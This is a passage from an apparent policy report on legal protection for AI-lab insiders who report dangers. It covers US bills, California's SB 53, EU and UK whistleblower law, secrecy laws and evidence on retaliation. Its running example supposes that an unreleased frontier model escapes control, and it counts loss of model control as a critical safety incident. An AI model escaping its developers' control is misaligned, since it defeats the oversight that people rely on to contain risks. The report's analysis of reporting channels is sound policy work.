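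On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. They had worked from the committee's bill and the version the House passed in July, so the final text would include a senator's amendment only if the committee or the negotiators had added it. The committee's announcement doesn't mention AI whistleblowers.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its whistleblower section resembles Grassley's bill, with the same double back pay and bar on forced arbitration. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law. By cross-reference, it also covers the disclosures that federal employees may make under their own whistleblower statute,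 including disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

A court might decide that the cross-reference gives private employees the same right to report dangers, or that rules written for civil servants don't fit a private company. A researcher deciding whether to report a danger shouldn't have to guess how a court would rule, and one more line in the definition would settle the question.

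In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. They developed it from the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill contains no protection against retaliation. It would create an official in the Commerce Department to whom developers and members of the public could report critical safety incidents in confidence. The official would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public, and confidentiality would not protect a researcher whose employer worked out who made the report.

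The FRONTIER Act could still help the researcher indirectly. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. If the company in the running example did not report the incident, it would probably be breaking federal law. Section 1102.5 already protects Californian employees who report violations of federal law, so the researcher would have a far stronger claim than today. The commerce secretary could also order a company to suspend training that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the researcher could report to an official with the power to act.

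The act would also weaken part of SB 53. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53 among the laws this provision targets. The provision does not list retaliation, so the right to report a catastrophic danger might survive. But the right to report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules would have very little practical value if California could not enforce those rules.

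Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, wanted a committee to consider the bill in September and to add language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan, a bill tracker, listed the bill that month as still pending in committee (*US HB9925*). Grassley's bill had made no more progress in the House, where wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed referral to a committee as the last action.

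| Proposal | Protects reports of danger where no law is broken? | Latest known stage, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792/H.R.3460) | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Introduced May 2025; House bill sent to the Education and Workforce Committee |
| Grassley–Coons defence-bill amendment | Yes | Proposed June 2026; negotiated defence bill released December 8 |
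| Great American AI Act | Unclear | Discussion draft, June 2026; partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R.9925) | No protection against retaliation | Introduced July 23, 2026; sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee |

### AIWI's criticisms

AIWI supports Grassley's bill but wants Congress to amend it. Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which the bill doesn't define and no other federal whistleblower law uses. An insider would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as proof that it had done enough.

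The managers in the running example would use that defence, since they read the results before deciding to continue. The reasonable-belief standard should help the researcher somewhat, because the researcher would have to prove only that it was reasonable to think the managers' response was inadequate. The wording also has an advantage that Gitau and colleagues don't discuss. It encourages insiders to tell the company first, since a company can't fail to respond to a danger it hasn't heard about. But Congress could directly require insiders to notify the company, as New York does, without making protection depend on a judgement about the company's response.

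The bill more clearly omits outside evaluators. A developer often gives a separate organisation access to a model before release. If one of that organisation's researchers finds that the developer has misreported the results, the bill doesn't protect them against the developer, because the developer is not their employer. AIWI would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Unpaid testers would still lack an adequate remedy. They have no wages to lose, so they would receive nothing from double back pay, and they would need a court to order the company to restore their access.

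Employees on work visas may have to leave the country before they can sue. The Great American draft would require an employee to complain to the Labor Department first and wait up to 180 days before going to court. A foreign researcher who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. AIWI would treat a company's withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation and let the employee stay and work for up to two years at a time while the case continued. Because winning does little for a researcher who has already left, the protection would begin with a credible complaint.

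AIWI would also protect some public disclosures. An insider could go to the press if official channels had failed, if they reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. The exception would not cover classified information. These conditions resemble the ones in the Right to Warn letter, and in both it is unclear when a channel has failed.

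Federal employees already have some protection for direct public disclosure, though Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. Congress could extend a similar right to AI insiders, with an exception for details that would help someone misuse a model.

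The other amendments would bring federal law closer to rules that exist elsewhere. AIWI wants a version of Rule 21F-17 for AI that would bar companies from imposing contracts that discourage reports. It also wants the law to presume retaliation if a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, and to protect people who report breaches of state AI laws. It proposes fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million, which is 5,000 times California's maximum.

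### What double back pay restores

Equity makes it hard to know how much an employee could recover under Grassley's bill. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets employees recover vested equity, and perhaps unvested equity. But courts have often treated the value of unvested shares as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not "wages". An employee deciding whether to speak therefore can't be sure that "back pay" includes equity.

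Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity, according to data that AIWI cites. Suppose the company dismisses an engineer with that pay for a protected disclosure, and the engineer is out of work for one year before winning the case.

| | Equity is 44% of pay | Equity is 57% of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and other cash lost | $312,000 | $240,000 |
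| Equity lost | $245,000 | $317,000 |
| Total lost | $557,000 | $557,000 |
| Double back pay, leaving out equity | $624,000 | $479,000 |
| Share of the loss restored | 112% | 86% |
| Double back pay, including equity | $1,114,000 | $1,114,000 |

If the court leaves equity out of the double back pay the law promises, the engineer would recover little more than the total pay lost, and less than that if equity made up over half of it. The engineer would also receive interest and legal costs. A court could award some compensatory damages for the shares, but the engineer couldn't count on it.

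One year's pay also understates what many insiders would lose. Equity grants usually vest over several years, commonly four. If the engineer loses the job after one year, is out of work for another, and then finds a job with the same salary but no shares, the loss is one year's cash and three years' equity, between $1.05 million and $1.19 million. Double back pay without equity would restore 60% of that at the lower equity share and 40% at the higher one. If the shares had meanwhile doubled in value, it would restore only 35% and 22%, respectively.

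Gitau and colleagues describe a remedy that covers 20 to 30% of the real harm, but they don't show how they got the figure. That figure is plausible for someone with a large unvested grant at a company whose value is rising fast, but too low for someone who quickly finds an equally well-paid job. AIWI proposes adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would also list clawing back equity as a form of retaliation, which would cover a threat like the one in OpenAI's exit paperwork.

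### The case for narrower protection

Companies' fear for their trade secrets is reasonable, and LawAI's suggestion of protecting only reports to a secure government office would largely address it. Protecting only employees responsible for safety incidents, as SB 53 does, may also improve the reports, because officials would receive fewer warnings from people who had misunderstood a test. LawAI criticizes SB 53 but accepts that these employees are among the best placed to judge a risk.

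Employers can also object that strong protection invites abuse. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety report first, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report. AIWI's 90-day presumption would strengthen the incentive to do this. A company might respond by keeping bad managers in safety-critical jobs, or by hiring fewer people who seem likely to complain.

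Modest legislation can also be easier to pass. SB 53 won approval from prominent opponents of SB 1047, the broader safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and LawAI's guide describes the early draft as written to minimise controversy. Passing a modest law protects more people than leaving an excellent bill in committee, where Grassley's has been.

The argument about secrets is the strongest of these, but it supports limiting who may receive a report, whereas California also limits who is protected and what they may report. A contractor who gives the attorney general a test result reveals no more to competitors than an employee who does the same, and information about a danger to 40 people is no more a trade secret than information about a danger to 60. The worry about abuse is a reason to be careful with the 90-day presumption, though a company that documents an employee's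 poor work before any report arrives should be able to meet the burden of proof.

### The researcher's legal position, recipient by recipient

A researcher in California should first check whether managers broke a rule, such as a step in the company's published framework, because reports of lawbreaking have the broadest protection. The report should identify any such violation and explain why the researcher believes the danger could reach SB 53's threshold. It should be written and dated, because a court can't find that a report contributed to a dismissal unless the company knew about it.

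Legal protection can depend on which government office receives the report. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has the staff to understand the results but doesn't regulate developers. It is probably a "federal authority" under SB 53, but it might not count as a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" under Grassley's bill. Reporting to congressional staff raises the opposite problem, because Grassley's bill names Congress but SB 53 doesn't. A covered employee could also send the report to California's attorney general, whom SB 53 names explicitly. However, LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear power to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

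In the table, "yes" means that the law protects disclosure to that recipient if the researcher also meets the condition in the first row. Secrecy and export-control laws can forbid some of these disclosures even where the table has "yes".

| | SB 53 | California's section 1102.5 | New York law, for staff there | Sarbanes-Oxley, for listed companies | Trade-secret immunity | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
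|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the researcher must report** | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Any breach of law | Substantial and specific danger or a breach of law | Fraud on investors | Suspected breach of law, in confidence | Breach of federal law, or a danger the company handled badly |
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Board | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Not needed | Probably |
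| The researcher's own lawyer | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| CAISI | Probably | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
| SEC | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Congressional committee | Unclear | Yes, if it is holding an inquiry | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Press or public | No | No | No | No | No | No |
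| Foreign government or international body | No | No | No | No | No | No |

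## Protection in Europe and Britain, and the limits set by secrecy law

No US whistleblower law clearly protects the researcher in the running example for telling a foreign regulator. But *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at frontier developers, explains that these companies have to follow EU rules as well as Californian ones. Several of them also employ researchers in London. An insider's protection in Europe depends mostly on which country's law governs the job, and secrecy law can override that protection almost anywhere.

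### The EU directive's three routes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) required all member states to pass laws protecting whistleblowers. It covers people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety and network security. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it is technically legal. But the directive does not cover dangers that no EU law addresses, so it is narrower than New York's law.

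An insider can report in three ways:

1. **Internally.** Companies with 50 or more workers must run a channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
2. **Externally.** The insider may go straight to a public authority without telling the company first. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
3. **Publicly.** The insider may go to the press or publish the information, but only under certain conditions.

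A public disclosure qualifies for protection if any one of these is true:

- The insider has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in the time allowed.
- The insider reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- The insider reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because someone may destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

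Telling only the company does not satisfy the first condition, although a guide to the directive by Koivula and Koch states that condition more loosely. The condition partly answers a question the Right to Warn letter left open, because it sets a date after which an insider can say the official process has failed. A court would still have to decide what counts as "appropriate action", and an authority that investigated and sided with the managers might well have done enough.

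The directive's protection is stronger than California's in several ways. Once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must prove otherwise. No contract can waive these rights. An insider who reveals a trade secret is not liable if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach. The directive also covers contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as breaches at other organisations they dealt with through work. An outside tester could therefore report a developer that doesn't employ them, which Grassley's bill in the US Senate would not allow for.

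### Article 87 and August 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements" of the Act, as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. This provision took effect on August 2, 2026. Until then, an insider had to argue that the problem also broke another law on the directive's list. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the directive already covered the whole AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. But the European Commission warned that protection would not apply automatically before August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

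In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. This law postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change Article 87 or its date. The Act's general starting date also stayed the same, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out. Protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act therefore began on schedule.

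The law is unsettled on whether every employee can rely on this protection. A directive works through national law, and employees generally can't enforce one directly against a private company. Koivula and Koch report that all member states had passed whistleblower laws by July 2025, but that the Commission had found gaps in several of them. They expected some states to be late in adding the AI Act to their laws. An employee in one of those states could argue that Article 87 of the Act is enough by itself, because the Act is a regulation and applies without national legislation. The company would answer that Article 87 only refers to a directive, which still needs national law to have any effect.

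Koivula and Koch say it is also unclear whether the directive protects reports of risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This matters more for the running example, because the researcher's model is unreleased. The researcher's best argument is that the directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", which allows a report before the breach happens. That argument works only if the company plans to sell the model in Europe without fixing the weakness.

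### The AI Office's channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it. AIWI calls the channel the first in the world dedicated to AI, though AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not neutral. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an insider can send documents in any EU language to a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving a name.

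Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the insider's consent to pass on identifying details. According to eucrim, the office has seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen to say whether it can handle the case, and three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional cases. An insider could easily use the European Commission's public *AI Act Complaints Tool* by mistake, and that tool warns that users must identify themselves.

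The AI Office's reporting channel welcomes reports of any activity that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, but the EU Whistleblower Directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law. An insider could therefore follow the office's instructions exactly and still have no legal claim if the company found out and dismissed them.

People employed in the United States can use the channel, but the directive won't normally protect them. Koivula and Koch explain that it applies only if EU law governs the professional relationship. Someone living in California on an Irish employment contract would qualify, and citizenship makes no difference. AIWI adds that some US staff may get protection through the SEC if their information shows that the company misled its investors, but they need to follow a separate procedure.

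An American might use the channel anyway because of the office's expertise. In an AIWI survey of frontier developers' staff, every respondent doubted that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. That result means little without the number of respondents, and the US government has gained expertise since then. The AI Office has also been enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. For AI systems under its supervision, the Digital Omnibus lets it search business premises, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But it can search only premises inside the EU, so it couldn't look for test logs in a San Francisco office.

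### British law

The directive does not apply in Britain, which left the EU in 2020. British protection comes from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblowing rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows one of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger listed in the Act. Danger to even one person's health or safety qualifies, whether or not the company has broken a law.

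The wrongdoing must have happened, be happening or be "likely" to happen. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A tribunal that applied this reading to safety would exclude a researcher's warning about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The researcher could reply that a model able to escape is endangering people now, just as a loose scaffold endangers pedestrians before it falls. No tribunal seems to have ruled on this argument for AI.

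The conditions get stricter as the disclosure moves further from the company. The UK government's *Whistleblowing: for prescribed persons* (2026) sets them out:

1. **The employer or a legal adviser.** A worker telling the employer needs only the reasonable beliefs described above. The rules for getting legal advice are looser still.
2. **A prescribed person**, meaning a regulator or other body on an official list. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that body's remit.
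3. **Anyone else, including the press.** The worker must believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably. One further condition must also apply: the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person, expects retaliation for doing so, fears that the employer will destroy evidence and has no prescribed person to tell, or is reporting an "exceptionally serious" failure.

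British law gives more protection than the EU directive to someone who has told only the company. That person can go to the press without contacting an authority or waiting three months, provided a tribunal agrees that doing so was reasonable. The law doesn't define "exceptionally serious", so lawyers can't say in advance whether a model's escape would qualify. The protection covers only workers, so an unpaid outside tester would probably have none.

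No prescribed body appears to have frontier AI as its remit. Under the November 2025 version of the government's list of prescribed people and bodies, data protection concerns go to the Information Commissioner and online safety concerns go to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The nearest fit for the running example is the Health and Safety Executive, which covers risks to the public from people's work, though it is not an obvious place to send the logs of an AI experiment. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has the right staff but doesn't seem to have prescribed status. The Security Industry Authority's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* reports that ministers added bodies to the list in June 2026, including the SIA itself, which regulates private security guards. A worker should check the current list, and can also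 tell their MP.

This could change. In October 2026 the government opened a consultation on the whistleblowing framework. The same month it proposed an amendment to its cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If the amendment passes, whoever uses those powers would be an obvious addition to the list.

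### Laws that punish a disclosure whatever its motive

Whistleblower laws mostly restrain employers, but other laws let companies sue insiders or let the state prosecute them. A good motive is often no defence.

Trade-secret law is the mildest of the secrecy laws in Europe, where the directive gives immunity, and in Britain, where a contract can't prevent a protected disclosure. US immunity doesn't cover reports to foreign officials. The Economic Espionage Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to disclose a stolen trade secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors don't have to show that the insider wanted money. It is unsettled whether a safety warning "benefits" the government that receives it, and how the Act applies to the AI Office, which belongs to a union of states rather than a single government.

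Export controls restrict technical data as well as goods. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the same US office. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the government can place a particular model under these controls at very short notice.

The legal risk depends largely on what the insider sends. The date of an escape and the managers' decision wouldn't help anyone build a model, so export controls probably don't cover them. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and the tools used in the escape are much riskier to send. US rules on hacking tools make an exception for technical information shared to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident, which should help an insider who warns the owner of the system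 the model reached.

The penalties are heaviest for state secrets. Under the US Espionage Act, giving national defence information to anyone not entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison for each count, and passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence. Courts have refused to let defendants argue that the public benefited. In Britain, the House of Lords held in *R v Shayler* (2002) that the Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence. The National Security Act 2023 added a sentence of up to 14 years for disclosing trade secrets on behalf of a foreign power or with the intention of benefiting one. A London researcher who took company files to a foreign ministry would have to persuade a jury that they meant to warn people, not to help that ministry's government.

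### When a project becomes classified

The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A company's privately funded test results don't become classified just because an official finds them alarming, but results from a government contract or from the NSA's classified tests can be secret from the start. US law makes an exception for information about nuclear weapon design, which it treats as secret no matter who produces it. A researcher who tests whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may therefore hold secret information before any official has seen it.

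Employees of most federal contractors also have some protection when they tell an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Contracts with intelligence agencies have separate, narrower rules. None of these laws permits an insider to give classified information to someone without clearance.

British law has a simpler rule, under which a disclosure isn't protected if the worker commits a crime by making it. A worker whose disclosure breaches the Official Secrets Act therefore faces prosecution and has no employment claim. The European Union's directive has a similar limit, since it does not affect national rules on classified information. The table compares the two cities, assuming that British law governs one job and American law the other.

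| What the insider discloses, and to whom | San Francisco | London |
|---|---|---|
| Company secret, to an authority at home | Protected if state law covers the person and the subject | Protected if the authority is prescribed for the subject, and possibly otherwise |
| Company secret, to the EU AI Office | No clear protection; the company could sue | Possibly protected as a wider disclosure |
| Company secret, to a foreign ministry | No protection; possible prosecution | Hard to justify; possible prosecution |
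| Classified information, to a cleared official at home | Lawful through approved channels, with limited protection | Lawful if officially authorised |
| Classified information, to the press or a foreign body | A crime | A crime, so no protection |

### Staff of Chinese developers

China has no whistleblower law for AI, but its general laws offer some protection. The Work Safety Law bars employers from firing workers or cutting their pay for reporting safety problems, but it concerns industrial accidents, and a court might not apply it to a model test. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report a threat to network security and requires the authorities to keep the reporter's identity confidential. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. That was an instruction to officials, and an engineer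 couldn't sue an employer for ignoring it.

All of these routes lead to the Chinese state, and disclosure abroad is very dangerous. Giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can bring a life sentence. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law to any documents or data that bear on national security, which could include a frontier model's test results. Chinese rules also forbid people to give details of an unpublished software vulnerability to foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product. A researcher in Beijing could therefore break the law by telling a foreign regulator how a model escaped, even to prevent another escape.

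Domestic warnings can be risky as well. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus, and withdrew the reprimand only after he had died of the virus. An employee of a Chinese developer that sells models in Europe can use the AI Office's anonymous inbox, but European law cannot protect them if their employer or the police identify them.

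### The running example in London and in San Francisco

Suppose the researcher works in the company's London office under a British contract and reports the escape to the AI Office. The EU directive doesn't protect the researcher, because EU law does not govern the job. The AI Office isn't a prescribed person under British law, so a tribunal would apply the conditions for wider disclosure. The researcher meets the main ones because they have already told their managers, believe their account is true and are not seeking a reward, which the AI Office doesn't offer.

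The tribunal would then ask whether it was reasonable to choose the AI Office. The office's expertise and confidentiality would help the researcher, as would the lack of a British regulator for frontier AI. The company would argue that the researcher should have tried the Health and Safety Executive first. British law accepts breaches of foreign law as wrongdoing, so the researcher could rely on a breach of the AI Act as well as on the danger to the public. The researcher's case is reasonable, but no tribunal seems to have decided one like it.

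If the same researcher worked in San Francisco under a Californian contract, the AI Office would still accept the report through the same inbox, but neither the EU directive nor SB 53 would protect the researcher for sending it. The researcher could first report to California's attorney general, and SB 53 would protect that report if the researcher is a covered employee and the danger is large enough. But if the company found out about both reports, it could still say that it dismissed the researcher for sending confidential material to the AI Office, a foreign authority, and that might be a lawful reason.

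The researcher in San Francisco should therefore contact the AI Office in Brussels only if it can do something that American officials can't, and should do so anonymously and with a lawyer's advice. If any of the test was classified, the researcher should not contact the AI Office about it from either city.

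## What happens to those who speak, and whether anyone acts

Besides knowing the law, someone deciding whether to speak needs to know how often employers retaliate and whether the recipient of the disclosure is likely to act. Nobody has tracked enough AI insiders to answer either question, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker based their proposals for rewards and anonymous reporting on the cases of 30 whistleblowers. They drew the names at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic articles to fill in 58 fields, such as the whistleblower's motives, the recipients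 they approached and how the employer responded.

The researchers left a field blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of the 30 cases: at least 17, and possibly three more in which the sources were inconclusive. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43 to 57% of the whistleblowers and helped those of 17 to 30%. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, followed by unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it.

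Only four people (13%) sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had leaked classified documents, later lost it. The 13% is probably much too low for whistleblowers in general, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because those who stay anonymous rarely get onto lists of famous whistleblowers. Even if the two lists were representative, a sample of only 30 cases would leave a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points on the retaliation figure.

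### Advice-line callers and winners of fraud cases

Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied 868 cases from the files of Public Concern at Work, a British charity whose advisers took notes when workers phoned for help in 2009 and 2010. Most of these workers had not succeeded in getting the problem fixed, since someone whose manager had fixed it would have had little reason to call.

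*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 whistleblowers from 17 US cases that drug companies had settled. They had used a law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, and all had received a payment.

| | Beri and Baker | Vandekerckhove and Phillips | Kesselheim and colleagues |
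|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 868 callers to a British advice line | 26 whistleblowers in drug-company fraud cases |
| Likely bias | Towards fame and success | Towards failure | Towards success |
| Tried inside the organisation first | 50% | 90% | 18 of the 22 employees |
| Suffered retaliation or pressure | 57–67% | 93% of the 331 who described management's response | 18 of the 22 employees |

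The British figure of 93% leaves out most callers, because they didn't mention how management had treated them. If none of those people suffered retaliation, the share falls to about 35%. Each of the three studies would also have picked up few employees whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem. The evidence therefore supports the claim that retaliation is common once a report has turned into a dispute, but not that most whistleblowers suffer it. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* describes more recent British research in which most participating whistleblowers felt that their employer had victimised them, but that result also depends on who agreed to take part.

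The drug-company cases show how much even successful whistleblowers can lose. The median payment was $3 million after tax and legal fees, but the cases took nearly five years on average. Only two of the 22 employees still worked in the industry afterwards. At least eight said the financial consequences had been devastating, and 13 of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems. Most thought the payment small compared with what they had lost, yet 22 felt what they had done was important. An AI researcher has fewer possible employers than a drug salesperson and, in most cases, no prospect of a payment.

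Both studies also show that reporting internally first makes it harder to report anonymously later. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that most people who used a hotline, audit team or similar internal channel had already raised the matter with someone else, usually a manager. Some of the drug-company whistleblowers filed their lawsuits under seal, but their earlier internal complaints made them obvious suspects. If the researcher in the running example has already objected to managers, the managers would soon work out who sent an anonymous report to a regulator a week later. An insider who wants to stay anonymous has to decide that before first raising the matter with a manager.

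### Which recipients act

Like AIWI's six cases, Beri and Baker's sample leaves out problems that companies fixed quietly, so it can't show which recipient works best. Suppose 1,000 insiders each report a danger to their managers, who fix 400 of the problems without publicity. Another 100 insiders go to the press, and ten of them force a change and become famous. A list of famous successes would contain ten disclosures to the press and no internal reports, although 40% of the internal reports led to a fix and only 10% of the press disclosures forced a change. The order of recipients is also misleading, because people generally stop reporting once somebody acts. In a collection of successes, the last recipient therefore gets the credit, even if evidence from earlier attempts was decisive.

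The British advice-line data are better for this purpose because they include failures and record each attempt separately. Vandekerckhove and Phillips counted a result as positive if the wrongdoing stopped or if the caller had high expectations of an investigation.

| Recipient | Positive result, first report | Positive result, second report |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
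| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Internal hotline, audit or compliance | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body, such as a professional association | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |
| Media | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

Regulators and other outside bodies look far better than managers, mostly because callers hoped that reporting to them would work. Over three rounds of reports, callers said the wrongdoing had stopped in only two of 69 reports to regulators and five of 57 to other outside bodies. The callers who went to a regulator may also have had stronger evidence than those who mentioned a worry to their line manager. And the bias towards failure lowers managers' figures most, because a worker whose manager solves the problem never phones. The table is decent evidence that a second complaint to management seldom helps after the first has failed,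 but it provides almost no evidence about going to the press.

The best-documented external channel is the SEC's. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips in 2024, so the number from everyone else rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000. Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips. An AI office could have the same difficulty if a few people, or their AI agents, flooded it with reports.

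| Fiscal year | People or awards | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 people | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 people | Over $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 awards | Over $158 million |

The 2024 total comes from National Law Review's *Highlights from the SEC Office of the Whistleblower 2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and the 2026 figures come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). Excluding the two prolific senders, the SEC made roughly one award for every 300 tips in 2025. This ratio doesn't measure how often the SEC acts on tips, because the SEC pays only when a case brings in more than $1 million in sanctions, often years after the tip, and a tip can prompt a useful investigation that never meets this condition. Awards also don't track enforcement closely. They rose in 2026 while enforcement actions fell to 348, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell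 a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

### The economics of rewards

Beri and Baker suggest giving AI insiders a higher share of fines than the SEC's 10 to 30%. They draw on a 2016 model by the economist Yehonatan Givati, which implies that the best reward is larger when a company gains more by breaking the law and when the whistleblower has more to lose.

The reward still has to be smaller than the sanction, to prevent collusion. If the fine were $10 million and the reward $12 million, a company and its employee could arrange a violation and gain $2 million between them. If the reward were 30% of the fine, they would lose $7 million.

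Rewards also attract false reports. These waste investigators' time, but they do more serious harm when they succeed, because punishing innocent companies weakens the incentive to obey the law. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of a $100 million fine if it breaks the law and a 5% chance, because of a false report, if it doesn't. Breaking the law then adds $35 million to its expected fines, which deters any violation worth less than that. If false reports raise the innocent company's risk to 30%, breaking the law adds only $10 million, and violations worth more than that are no longer deterred. An office can therefore tolerate thousands of bad tips if it has enough skilled staff to reject them. Rejecting them would be harder with AI than with fraud, because experts can read the same test results and disagree about the danger.

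Another objection is that money may crowd out moral motives. Someone who would have reported out of duty may hold back if colleagues will assume they did it for the money. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have some moral motive, so losing that motive would matter. They cite a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier, which found that rewards make people in experiments more likely to report, but that the evidence is conflicting on whether rewards crowd out moral motives. Beri and Baker's own cases can't settle the question, since only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

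All 26 drug-company whistleblowers said the money had not motivated them to sue, and only six had set out to use the law that paid them. Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm, doubted this, pointing to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from settlements with drug companies. One company's payout is poor evidence about the motives of 26 individuals, but the firm was right to be sceptical, because few people tell an interviewer that they did it for money. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge this problem. On balance, rewards probably bring in more people than they put off.

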